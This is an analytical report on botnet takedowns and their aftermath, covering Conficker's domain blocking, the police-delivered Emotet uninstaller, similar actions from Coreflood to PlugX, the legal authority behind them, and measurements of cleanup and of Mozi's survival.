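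Accounts differ on how many registries helped. According to Microsoft's account in CircleID, ICANN had all 110 on board by 1 April. Piscitello says that some operators would not block domains without a court order, and the Rendon Group says only that the vast majority cooperated. Piscitello and the Rendon Group both drew on the people who did the negotiating, so their version is probably closer to the truth. Given the arithmetic above, the difference between 110 registries and 108 is serious.

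ICANN and the companies that run generic domain endings later set up a standard procedure for waiving contract terms in an emergency. One security expert told Piscitello that people who break the rules once get some leeway, but a second attempt would face harsher judgement.

### The quiet first of April and version E

Leder and Werner found the start date, April 1, written into version C's code. Newspapers and television reported it, and by late March much of the coverage was about what would happen to the internet that day. The Working Group did not expect a disaster and had told reporters so. April 1 was only the first day on which C machines would try the new domain names, and Conficker's writers had little reason to attack while everybody was watching. The day passed quietly, and according to the Rendon Group, the defenders had blocked all of that day's names.

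Six days later the writers released version E without using the domain names. Version C machines formed a peer-to-peer network. Each one scanned the internet for others, and when two connected, the one with newer code sent it to the other. SRI International found that every file in this network carries a signature, which the receiving machine checks for itself, so the writers could give a signed program to a few machines and the network would spread it to the rest. Symantec had warned on 27 March that even the 1 percent of machines reached through a single domain name would be enough to start this process.

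Some members of the Working Group came to think that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to keep them busy while the peer-to-peer network spread updates. There is no direct evidence that the writers intended this, but it was the effect. Hundreds of people around the world spent weeks responding to a formula the writers had changed, while the new version could update itself by a route that none of them could block.

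Version E installed a spam program called Waledac on machines running version C, along with a fake antivirus program that warned of invented infections and demanded money to remove them. On 3 May it deleted itself, leaving version C in place. Conficker's writers seem to have rented out the machines for a month. The Rendon Group thinks they gave another criminal group access, though it could not establish what they earned. Conficker's writers are not known to have sent the worm any further updates.

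### A worm with no operator goes on spreading

Cutting off the writers did not stop Conficker from infecting new computers. In May 2009, with the domain names used by the A and B variants blocked, Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time.

Conficker's numbers depended heavily on its copying code, as the different versions show. In *Conficker.C*, Fitzgibbon and Wood (2009) describe version C as a move away from open spreading towards stealth and resilience. Sinkholes recorded version C, which had escaped the defenders' control, at more than a million internet addresses in April but only 300,000 to 400,000 by early December. Versions A and B, which the defenders had under control, kept attacking other computers and levelled off at around six million addresses over the same year. Address counts are rough, but counting errors are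 unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Microsoft had hoped blocking would give its customers time to install the fix. One member recalled that in February the group believed it could "patch our way out of the problem". But many people never installed the fix, and infections lasted for years.

### How much the blocking achieved

The Conficker Working Group sees its main success as preventing the worm's writers from controlling the botnet. All but one of the people the Rendon Group interviewed agreed, some with reservations.

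There is good evidence that they are right about the A and B machines. Conficker's writers clearly wanted those machines, because they upgraded them when domain names became available in March. After the group tightened its checks, no more A or B machines received updates. The writers also rewrote their software twice in ways that make sense mainly as responses to the blocking.

It is much harder to show that the blocking prevented a major attack, as many members believe it did. Nobody has found a plan for one. From late November 2008 until early February 2009, the defenders held only some of the domain names, and Porras and colleagues could not confirm that the writers used any of them in that time. After April, the writers could reach several hundred thousand machines running version C through a peer-to-peer network that the group could not shut down, but they did nothing with it once version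 E had run its course. Something other than blocked domain names must have stopped them, and it might also have kept them from using the machines running versions A and B.

Conficker's operators may have been frightened off. Microsoft's reward was still on offer, and Conficker had been on the evening news. If so, the Working Group deserves part of the credit, though more for creating much of the publicity than for blocking domains. The operators may also have been ordinary criminals who made some money and moved on. Version A had tried every five minutes to download a fake antivirus program from a fixed address, and version E installed another one five months later. Some analysts found this too mundane for such well-made software and suspected a diversion. The simpler explanation is that selling fake antivirus software was the business all along, which fits the code in both versions.

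The Conficker defence held, but the worm's author, for whatever reason, stopped trying to get past it. Several interviewees thought that a determined author would have found a gap. The arithmetic supports this view, as does the Rendon Group's remark that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest".

### No agreed end

The group first discussed how to end the effort on a conference call in late February 2009, but reached no decision. Registries wanted to know how long they would have to keep blocking names for one worm. Nearly all of the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some then dropped out of the version C effort. ICANN had waived its own fees, but the registries still paid the staff who blocked names and investigated matches with real websites. The group kept blocking names for versions A and B because millions of machines still ran them, and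 the worm's writers could have retaken those machines if the blocking had stopped.

Volunteers did the work, many of them at night and on weekends because they had full-time jobs. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one of them said, "because they'd quit." The mailing list grew from nine people to at least 300 by late March, and some members suspected that Conficker's writers were reading it. Splitting into smaller teams helped, though people then lost track of what the other teams were doing. A few interviewees thought that a staff of two or three people might have prevented some of the errors in March, while others thought that errors might have happened anyway.

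When the Rendon Group asked members of the Conficker Working Group what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a long effort. One member described work on the worm's code and encryption that would have taken at least six months, which nobody started because nobody expected the working group to last that long.

Working on Conficker also left the group with less attention for other threats. When asked whether the security community could have handled two worms like Conficker at once, one member said that in a sense it had already failed to. The member said that Zeus, a profitable piece of criminal malware, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

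## Sending commands to infected machines: Emotet and other cases

Millions of machines infected with Conficker were contacting defenders' servers for a file to run, but the defenders could not send one that would pass the worm's signature check. On 26 January 2021, police began sending a file to computers infected with Emotet, and the malware installed it as a routine update. Three months later, the file shut Emotet down on those machines. Police could do this because Emotet's operators ran it from servers, and by 26 January investigators controlled enough of those servers to send commands in the operators' place.

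### Emotet's business

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking Trojan, a program that steals bank logins. Its operators later began infecting computers and charging other criminals to install software on them, such as TrickBot, which steals credentials, or Ryuk, ransomware that encrypts the victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. The infections came through emails that, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint press release with the European police agency Europol, carried Word documents disguised as invoices, shipping notices or information about Covid-19. When a recipient clicked to enable macros, the code hidden in the document ran.

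In 2017 an infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million. The district called the FBI, whose investigation expanded from that case. Newman (2021), *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, describes the case. It is an FBI agent's sworn statement and one of the clearest public descriptions of Emotet's servers.

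Newman describes three tiers of servers. Each infected computer carried a list of dozens of IP addresses of Tier 1 servers, mostly ordinary web servers that the gang had broken into without their owners noticing. About every fifteen minutes, the malware tried these addresses in turn. A Tier 1 server passed the encrypted traffic to a Tier 2 server, which passed it to Tier 3. The operators used control panels on Tier 3 to send out new versions of Emotet or a customer's ransomware. They rented the Tier 2 and Tier 3 machines.

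Blocking Tier 1 would have done the gang little harm, since it could break into more websites and send the bots a new list. The botnet also had no formula for generating domain names that researchers could run ahead of time, as they had with Conficker. Its weak point was at the back, where the whole botnet depended on a much smaller number of rented computers.

### Finding the servers

German investigators began working on Emotet in August 2018. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram 2022), a talk by a prosecutor at the Frankfurt office that led the case, describes a lucky start. The German federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), learned of a server in Brazil that supplied malware to Emotet's victims. Anyone could read its log files, which pointed to a machine in Germany. Watching that machine ultimately did not help, but the BKA got better leads by analyzing the malware, and the investigators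 went on to intercept the traffic of many more servers.

Some of those servers were abroad, so the Germans needed police in other countries to act on them at the same time. *Pow! Emotet's down. Is it out?* (2021), which the security company Malwarebytes published the day after the raids, explains that the timing mattered because Emotet was three botnets with separate controllers, and a surviving part could have rebuilt the rest.

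### The operation, step by step

On 26 January the police seized 17 servers in Germany and others in at least seven more countries. According to *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), a blog post that summarises the BKA's statement, in Ukraine the police took control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators.

The police then replaced the Emotet program with their own file on some of the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers. Bots already fetched updates through these servers, so each bot downloaded and ran the police file the next time it looked for an update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of Tier 1 addresses with addresses of police servers. The bot then contacted only the police servers, which logged its address and passed nothing on. If the gang had set up new servers, these bots would have had neither the new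 addresses nor the right keys.

Hasherezade and Segura (2021), two researchers at Malwarebytes, analyzed the file and found that it was a modified version of Emotet. If it ran before a certain date, it installed itself under a random name, set itself to start with Windows, and loaded a component that closely resembled the ordinary Emotet bot but reported to the police. If it ran after that date, it uninstalled itself. The first researcher to describe the file had given the date as 25 March 2021, but the code counts months from zero, so the correct date was 25 April.

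On 25 April the file did little more than end Emotet's processes and remove the settings that made it start automatically. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes Malwarebytes' finding that the uninstall routine also tried to move the Emotet file to a temporary folder and failed. Bertram says the gang's original program stayed on each machine in quarantine.

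### Who wrote the file, and why it waited until April

Early reports credited the Dutch police. Malwarebytes repeated that account in January, as did SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) in April. Newman refers only to a trusted foreign partner and stresses that its agents, not the FBI's, put the file on the servers.

The BKA's statement of 27 January largely settles who was responsible for the file. The BKA wrote that it had arranged the quarantine of Emotet on the affected systems and the change in the malware's communication settings, both of which the file carried out. A Europol spokesperson later confirmed to SearchSecurity that the BKA had led the uninstallation and that Europol had taken no part. None of these officials named the programmers. The Dutch probably helped deliver the file, since Bertram lists "legal hacking" under a new Dutch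 law among the measures that the German prosecutors had to fit into their requests for help. A file produced under German leadership and placed on servers in the Netherlands would explain both versions.

The BKA said it left the malware in place so that it could identify the infected systems to secure evidence, and so that their users could clean them completely. Hasherezade and Segura had similarly guessed that administrators needed time to check for other infections. The second reason is the better one for victims, because a company whose Emotet infection disappeared overnight without notice might never have looked for the TrickBot infection that Emotet had let in.

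During the three months, the police passed the logged addresses to national computer emergency teams. In Germany the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, notified internet providers, which were supposed to tell their customers. On 16 April the BKA published a detection pattern that administrators could use to search for remaining traces.

### How many machines

The published figures for Emotet differ by a factor of more than thirty, mostly because they count different things.

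| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | Addresses of machines infected at some time between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021 | Newman |
| About 1 million | Machines said to be losing Emotet on 25 April 2021 | SecurityWeek |
| More than 50,000 | Machines redirected to police servers | Bertram |
| More than 45,000 | Machines in the United States, out of the 1.6 million | Newman |
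| About 2,000 | Machines in the United States that had the police file by 19 February 2021 | Newman |

The largest number is a count of internet addresses over almost ten months, so it can include the same computer many times. *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the Justice Department's January press release, gives the same total for a period ending five days earlier. The figure of a million seems to be a January estimate that journalists repeated. Krebs on Security (2021) reported on 27 January that investigators hoped to quarantine more than a million Windows systems, and SecurityWeek used the same round number for the size of the botnet before the takedown.

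The BKA's figure of 50,000 is much better evidence of how many machines the police reached, because those machines contacted the BKA's servers. It also fits the American numbers. After three and a half weeks, the file had reached about 4 percent of the American machines on the list, and 50,000 is about 3 percent of 1.6 million.

Newman explains that a computer got the file only if it was switched on and contacted a server where the police had made the swap. That can't fully explain the shortfall, because a computer in use for eight hours a day would have made more than 700 rounds of attempts in that time. Many of the missing machines were probably already clean, or were extra addresses of the same computer. Others may have lost their path to the file when the police and hosting companies shut the servers that led to it. Nobody has published numbers that would separate these explanations.

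### What the police left behind, and Emotet's return

The police file did nothing about the software that Emotet's customers had already installed. The Justice Department acknowledged this and said the aim was to prevent further malware from arriving. On the day of the announcement, Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, warned that TrickBot and Qakbot, two programs associated with Emotet, remained active and often led to ransomware. ASIS's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021) quotes both Hutchins and a more optimistic researcher who had taken part in the operation. The second researcher said that the police had found and seized all of the gang's backups, so recovery would be very hard.

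Emotet returned less than ten months after its takedown. On 16 November 2021 the German agency BSI warned in *Erneuter Versand von Emotet-Spam* (2021) that several sources had seen a new variant being distributed the day before. The operators restarted by having TrickBot install Emotet on machines that TrickBot already controlled. This reversed the earlier arrangement, in which Emotet had installed TrickBot.

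The January operation kept the old bots out of the gang's hands, and the new Emotet had to start from other infections. But the code, the know-how and the customers had survived. New Emotet spam went out in bursts through 2022 and into the spring of 2023. The malware seems to have been dormant since then, and it is unclear why its operators stopped.

### Other commands, from Coreflood to PlugX

Europol took Emotet down from the inside with a method similar to one the FBI had used ten years earlier, though Europol called it "unique and new".

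Coreflood was a botnet that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers. In April 2011 the Justice Department got a court order in Connecticut to seize five of its command servers and 29 domain names, and to run a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the substitute, the server sent a command that made the malware exit. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to send the command each time. Within about ten days, the daily number of contacts from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The malware also had an uninstall command, but the FBI used it only on machines whose owners gave written consent, about 19,000 in all.

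The WannaCry case was partly an accident. WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm, and on 12 May 2017 it was disabling hospitals and companies around the world. Hutchins found a long, meaningless domain name in its code, saw that nobody owned it, and registered it for about ten dollars to run a sinkhole. He didn't know that each new copy tried to reach that name first and quit if it got an answer. Registering the name halted most new infections, though it recovered no files. WannaCry's creators may have included the check to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request. Copies on networks that blocked direct web access couldn't reach the name and kept running, and versions without the check soon appeared.

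Retadup was a worm that infected Windows computers, mainly in Latin America, and mostly used them to mine cryptocurrency. The antivirus company Avast noticed a flaw in how the infected computers communicated with their command server. Whoever ran the server could make the malware delete itself without running any additional code on the victim's computer. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast went to the French gendarmerie, which obtained a prosecutor's approval and replaced the criminals' server with a disinfection server in July 2019. Within about two months, the new server had removed Retadup from some 850,000 computers. Avast had worried that if the operators noticed too soon, they would push ransomware to all the infected computers.

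Qakbot, which Hutchins had named among the malware Emotet left behind, lasted until August 2023. The FBI redirected its traffic to servers under FBI control, which instructed the bots to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers and the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller did not remove other malware.

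PlugX is a remote-control tool that Chinese state-backed hackers have used for years. One version copied itself through USB sticks and contacted a single fixed address, which its operators later abandoned. The French security company Sekoia took over the address in September 2023 for seven dollars, and soon around 100,000 infected addresses were contacting it each day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself and accepted it from whoever held the address. Sekoia let each country's authorities decide whether to have the command sent to machines on their territory. In the United States this took repeated applications to a court, the last of them the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant. By January 2025 the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,250 American computers. Infected USB sticks that were not plugged in at the time can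 still start it again.

Botnet takedowns in 2026 have been large, but a takedown does not always involve sending commands to infected machines. Tsvetkova (2026) reported for Reuters that in March the United States, Germany and Canada took down the infrastructure of four botnets with more than three million devices between them, mostly webcams, video recorders and routers. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that in September authorities and security experts brought down Sality, which had survived so long because of its peer-to-peer design. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, describes a smaller action in November, in which federal authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized domain names that its operators used. Gootloader had led to ransomware attacks on at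 least 44 American victims.

### What the bots already trusted

In all six command cases, from Coreflood to PlugX, the defenders succeeded by taking control of something the malware already responded to. For Coreflood, Retadup, Emotet and Qakbot, this was a command server or the traffic meant for one. For WannaCry it was a domain name anyone could have bought, and for PlugX it was an address its owners had given up.

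None of this required breaking the malware's cryptography. Emotet encrypted its traffic, but the police had the machines at the other end. Encryption protects messages from people in the middle, and it is no help once someone else is sitting at the operator's desk. Conficker's signed updates guarded against that, because its writers never had to put the signing key on a machine that defenders could seize. (The unknown sender of Mozi's shutdown order in 2023 did produce an update that the bots accepted, which is a large part of why suspicion fell on its creators.)

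If Emotet's operators had kept such a key offline, the police could still have seized the servers and cut the bots off, but they would have had great trouble changing anything on the victims' machines. The practice was well known by 2021. Perhaps the operators thought three tiers of servers were enough protection, or found it inconvenient to sign every customer's software by hand.

A captured server is useful only while bots still connect to it, and an operator who notices the capture can redirect them within minutes. Police in eight countries therefore had to act against Emotet on the same day, and Avast kept quiet about Retadup for the same reason. PlugX was easier because its operators had abandoned it.

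### Stop, or uninstall

An Emotet bot would install any program its server sent, which is what the gang's customers paid for. The police could have used the same access to install an antivirus scanner, close the hole that let the malware in, or put a warning on the screen, but they did not. The commands in these cases told the malware to quit, to delete itself or, for Emotet, to report to another server and delete itself later.

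A reply from WannaCry's domain could only make the worm quit. In the other cases, the limits on outside control were largely a choice. Newman asked for authority over the malware's keys, its server lists, and the address data needed to tell whether the gang still controlled a machine. The warrant excluded any other content and any other change to how the computers worked.

The FBI was just as restrained in April 2021, when it removed web shells from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. A web shell is a small script that an intruder leaves on a server to send it commands through a web address. The FBI sent each shell a command to delete itself but did not repair the flaw the intruders had used, so the servers remained vulnerable. Lowery and McIntyre's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* made the operation public once it was over.

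Defenders have steered botnets in the sense that they chose what the malware did next, but almost every choice was a way of stopping it. Nobody in these cases tried to keep a captured botnet running for a useful purpose, and the law in the countries concerned would hardly have allowed it.

### Legal authority

US authorities acted against Coreflood through a civil lawsuit and a restraining order. Later US operations have relied on search warrants under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41, which was amended in December 2016. Before then, a magistrate judge could mostly authorise searches only in the judge's own district, which was too narrow for a botnet spread across the country.

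Rule 41(b)(6)(B) now lets one judge approve remote searches anywhere if three conditions hold. The investigation must concern the crime of intentionally damaging computers by sending them code, the machines must be "protected computers" that someone has damaged without authorisation, and they must be in five or more districts. The first two are easy to meet, since any computer on the internet counts as protected, and "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or programs. For the third, Newman listed eight districts, from Massachusetts to South Dakota. Prosecutors in Alaska used the same rule in *Application for a Search Warrant*, their request for permission to disrupt the Kelihos botnet.

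The rule covers searching, seizing and copying but does not mention altering. Newman fitted the operation to it by describing the malware's keys and server list as things to seize, so that changing them on the victim's computer counts as taking them from the criminals. This is a neat solution but something of a stretch, because the file also wrote new keys and a new list and, on 25 April, switched the program off. The affidavit describes the new keys and list but does not mention the uninstall date.

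Newman sought the warrant "out of an abundance of caution", since foreign police had placed the file on a foreign server and American law might not have applied. The FBI wanted a warrant in case a court later treated it and the foreign police as partners in one operation. Each Emotet warrant lasted at most fourteen days, and the one Newman applied for in February was the fourth.

The Germans had a harder time finding a legal basis. The IP addresses of Emotet's servers kept changing, so an order naming particular machines would have gone out of date within days. Bertram describes the solution as a "hybrid" court order, which combined seizure with the use of technical means and automatically covered newly discovered systems. The prosecutors also relied on powers they took to be implied by the ones they had. All of this fell under criminal procedure, whose purpose is to secure evidence. The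 BKA gave that same purpose as its reason for the quarantine, but an uninstaller secures no evidence, so criminal procedure is a poor fit for it.

The German government's June bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would give the federal criminal police (BKA) a direct power to read, delete or alter malware data on a computer that is the source of a danger, without the owner's knowledge and even where this unavoidably affects other people. The police must limit the intervention to the malware and the traces of the attack as far as they can, and undo their own changes afterwards where possible. The bill budgets about €34 million a year for 264 new BKA posts. The Bundestag voted on it on 12 November (Hausding, *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026), and the governing parties passed it (*Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence*, 2026). The upper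 house has since approved it too (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026).

### The objection to altering strangers' computers

Hasherezade and Segura called sending code through a botnet, even with good intentions, "a thorny topic". One objection is that the owner of an infected computer has done nothing wrong, usually doesn't know about the infection, and hasn't agreed to let any country's police change what runs on the machine.

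Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the Coreflood plan in 2011, arguing that nobody could be certain what the command would do on other people's computers, one of which might be running something important. An infected machine in a hospital might differ from the ones analysts tested the command on.

Officials have replied mainly by pointing to the limits they set. The Justice Department wrote that the Emotet action affected only what the criminals had installed, not the information of the computers' owners and users. Its application to remove Qakbot, made under the same rule, also ruled out collecting the content of anyone's communications (Justice Department, 2023). For Coreflood, the FBI addressed the worry about harm by using a command that a restart would undo, and it asked permission before deleting anything.

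These replies deal with privacy better than with consent. By the time of Emotet, the FBI had stopped asking owners first and relied on a judge's warrant instead. The practical case for this is strong, because few owners of Coreflood machines ever signed the consent form, and most victims would otherwise have been left with a criminal gang controlling their computers. No serious damage from any of these commands has come to light, but owners who don't know that the police changed their machines are unlikely to connect a later fault to the change.

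The German bill gives the owner more protection on paper. If an intervention would let the police collect data from a private computer without consent, there must be an urgent danger, for example to many people's systems, and the police must have a court order. In an emergency a senior BKA official can issue the order, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. As the bill is worded, a command that only deletes malware and sends nothing back may not need a court order. The BKA must notify the owner afterwards, though it can delay this. It can also forbid the companies involved from telling the people affected, but needs a court's approval to extend the ban beyond twelve months.

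## After a takedown: cleanup, survival and return

Most takedowns leave the malware on the machines. The police who took over Emotet could make it shut itself down, but nobody managed that with Conficker, so removing it depended on millions of owners, their antivirus software and their internet providers. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs to measure how fast the cleanup went. The worm was still running on nearly a million machines when their data ended in September 2014, more than five years after defenders had cut it off from its writers.

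### How fast Conficker declined

The team compared 62 countries: most members of the OECD and the European Union, and others with many infected machines. For each country they took the number of infected addresses per broadband subscriber and fitted a curve in two pieces. Up to the peak, the number of bots in week t follows

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

and after the peak it follows

bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P)).

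The first piece is logistic growth. Infections grow at rate r while vulnerable machines are plentiful, then level off towards a ceiling K, and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth. In the second piece, H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week of the peak, and γ is the fraction of the remaining bots that disappears each week.

The team also tried models borrowed from epidemiology. The basic one assumes that a machine that recovers can't catch the worm again, but reinfection was a serious problem for some companies. In some countries, quite different settings of the model also fitted the data equally well, so the settings couldn't be used to compare policies. The two-piece curve assumes less about how the worm behaves, and it fitted every country closely.

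Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries, at from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent of broadband subscribers. At the median decay rate of 0.009 a week, the number of bots fell 37 percent in a year. It fell about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest.

At a decay rate of 0.009 a week, the infected population halves about every 77 weeks (ln 2 / 0.009). Falling from a million machines to a thousand would take about 767 weeks (ln 1,000 / 0.009), or nearly 15 years, until about 2029.

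Even this is probably optimistic, because infections decline at different speeds in different countries, and the slow countries make up a growing share of what is left. Suppose half of the million machines are in countries with a rate of 0.005 and half in countries with a rate of 0.013. The average is still 0.009, but after 767 weeks almost 10,800 machines remain, nearly all of them in the slow countries.

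Asghari and colleagues call γ a cleanup rate, but strictly it is a net figure. Conficker was still infecting machines throughout, so owners must have been cleaning or discarding more than 37 percent of them a year. The spread certainly hadn't stopped by 2017, when the security company Trend Micro tallied over 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. (That is a total for the year, so it can't be compared with the number of machines infected at one time.)

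### Why the national cleanup centres made no visible difference

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. The centres collect data on infected machines and pass it to internet providers, which are supposed to warn their customers. They also offer help through a website and sometimes a call centre. Asghari and colleagues expected infections to fall faster in these countries but found no sign that they did. A test comparing decay rates in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the centres had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

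One group had only a handful of countries, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it is less likely to have missed a large one.

The study considered whether the infected machines were in places the centres didn't reach, such as company or university networks. In Germany, most were not, since retail internet providers had 89 percent of them in 2010 and 82 percent in 2013. In the Netherlands, the providers' share fell from 72 to 37 percent over the same period. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own cleanup programmes. The study treats this drop as a minor deviation, but it may be the best sign in the data that providers can speed up cleanup when they try.

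A likelier explanation is that providers received the Conficker data and did little with it. People involved in the German and Dutch initiatives said that the data had gone out. A provider pays for every customer it helps, and a botnet that nobody commands looks like a low priority. Asghari and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a machine with Conficker is vulnerable to other malware too. They compared the Conficker logs with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that about 15 percent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Address reassignment may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still showed a 6 percent overlap, even though each botnet covered only a small fraction of internet users.

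Two North American providers said they had notified customers about Conficker. Some customers ignored repeated warnings, and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Licensing rules also kept the providers from handing out a removal tool, so they had to send people to other companies' websites.

Differences between countries had more to do with how developed their information technology was and how much unlicensed software they used. At the peak, countries with little-developed information technology had about 2.2 times as many infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version as countries where it was highly developed, and countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many as countries with little. Together the two factors accounted for 78 percent of the variation. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update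 will disable the copy, and this also turns off the automatic removal of malware.

These factors explain how high infections rose, but the speed of the decline is harder to explain. The replacement of old computers doesn't fully account for it, because in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista did. The owners of infected machines were therefore slower than average to upgrade, and notifications don't seem to reach them either. Finland, which has had a notification system since 2005, has kept its infection rates low for years, and the study takes this as evidence that sustained effort works. It also recommends long-term funding for sinkholes, because providers can't act without the data that sinkholes collect. In 2019 the Shadowserver Foundation was still running sinkholes for more than 20 strains of malware that criminals had controlled through a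 platform called Avalanche, according to its *News & Insights* page.

### Mozi's shutdown

Conficker faded slowly after defenders cut it off, but Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, video recorders and cameras, seemed to vanish suddenly. Its activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. On 27 September, the security company ESET found the apparent cause. Someone had sent the bots a configuration file eight times, each time telling them to download and install an update.

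The update stopped the running Mozi program, replaced it, and set itself to restart after a reboot in the same way. It also ran some configuration commands on the device, turned off its remote-login services and blocked several network ports, which made the device harder to reach from outside. A later version pinged a remote server, probably so the sender could count the devices.

The bots accepted the instruction because it carried a valid signature, and the new program shared a lot of code with the original Mozi. ESET therefore suspected that either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had made the creators cooperate had sent the file. No one has come forward as the sender. The Record reports that Chinese authorities arrested the creators in 2021 and that Mozi had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019.

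The file explains the August collapse very well, but the link between the two is an inference, less settled than most accounts suggest. ESET found the file seven weeks after the collapse in India, and the server that hosted it was first seen only on 20 September.

### How Mozi carries on without anyone in charge

In 2025, Mohammed and colleagues counted an average of 12,501 devices a day infected with Mozi, only about a quarter fewer than the 17,000 a day that an earlier crawl had found before the shutdown. The comparison is rough because the methods differ. Mozi devices made up 80.8 percent of all the addresses that tried to break into the team's reactive telescope by running code remotely. The team also tracked a botnet that somebody was still operating, and recorded 2,866 attacking addresses and seven servers distributing its malware. For Mozi they recorded 165,989 such servers, because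 each infected device distributes the malware.

That self-sufficiency lets Mozi survive without maintainers. The newest flaw its bots exploit dates from 2022, and most are several years older. The botnet can keep going without new flaws as long as enough neglected devices remain online.

A simplified example shows why a one-off cleanup may not last. Suppose 20,000 devices are vulnerable, and a single bot among clean devices would infect 2.5 others before losing the infection. As the botnet grows, more of its attacks hit devices that already have Mozi, so it levels off at 12,000 bots, when 40 percent of the devices are clean and each bot infects one other on average. Now suppose an update cleans 99 percent of the bots. The remaining 120 are again surrounded by mostly clean devices, and if an infection lasts about two days, as the average Mozi infection did, the botnet is back near 12,000 in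 under two weeks. Permanently protecting a little over 60 percent of the vulnerable devices would instead end the spread in this example.

The 2023 update protected devices by blocking ports, but Mozi survived, perhaps because the update missed many bots, owners wiped the protection when they reset their devices, or enough new vulnerable devices came online. Mohammed and colleagues know of no other study of Mozi after the shutdown, so nobody can say when the number of bots recovered.

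The researchers do have evidence that new devices matter. In September 2025 infections in Pakistan rose suddenly, mostly at one internet provider, where the number of attacking addresses went from 4 to 1,014. The number of bot identifiers per address stayed steady, so reassigned or newly separated addresses can't explain the rise. The team suspects that somebody connected a batch of old equipment. Later attacks from those networks mostly used a flaw in an old Netgear router, but this is only weak support, because an attack shows what kind of device a bot is trying to infect, not what kind it is running on.

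### The well-connected devices

A Mozi bot keeps a neighbour on its list for as long as the neighbour answers its messages. Most neighbours soon drop out, but a device that stays infected for weeks gets onto more and more lists and stays on them. Mohammed and colleagues found 710 of these devices, which they call supernodes. They lasted 13 days on average, and almost 97 percent of all bots listed at least one of them at some point. Of all the devices, 83 stayed active throughout the measurement period, and 71 percent of the other bots listed at least one of those 83.

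Supernodes hold the network together, so when thousands of bots disappear in a day, the rest still have neighbours in common and can pass files along. The team therefore suggests that defenders target the supernodes, or fill the bots' lists with false entries to cut the bots off from each other.

Either method would probably hurt a returning operator more than it would hurt Mozi. Infecting new devices doesn't require a well-connected network, but passing on configuration files does, and the bots still check for them. The team saw five configurations in circulation, all old, two of which directed bots to report to an address that is still registered but appears to be offline. Anyone with the signing key could send a sixth, but breaking up the network now would make that much harder.

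### Measuring takedowns across many botnets

Conficker and Mozi are unusual because researchers watched them for months or years. Other teams have looked for data covering many botnets at once to find out how takedowns usually go.

Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras* (2013), checked whether three takedowns had caught all of a botnet's domain names. They took the names listed in court documents and used historical records of domain lookups to find others that had pointed to the same servers in the week before the takedown. They kept those that known malware used or that a scoring system rated as probably malicious, then compared daily lookups for both sets of names. If the defenders had missed nothing, both sets would have had about the same number of lookups.

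In September 2012 Microsoft took over the name servers of 3322.org, a Chinese domain whose subdomains criminals used heavily. Known malware also used other names that pointed to the same servers, and these still got about 14 times as many lookups as the blocked names. In March 2012, Microsoft's sinkhole for a botnet built with the Zeus kit took in names that the court order didn't list, and apparently some that another group of defenders was already sinkholing.

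The September 2011 takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet, looked cleaner because lookups for the seized names stopped at once. But Kelihos bots could also find each other directly, as Conficker's version C could, and new variants soon appeared. Nadji and colleagues then tested malware from 45 live botnets by making their usual servers seem unavailable. Of these, 25 had no fallback, 17 had only a fixed list of spare names, two generated new names, and one used a peer-to-peer network. They concluded that blocking domain names would be enough to disable 42 of the 45. That conclusion covers whether defenders could cut off the operators, but not whether the operators would build something new.

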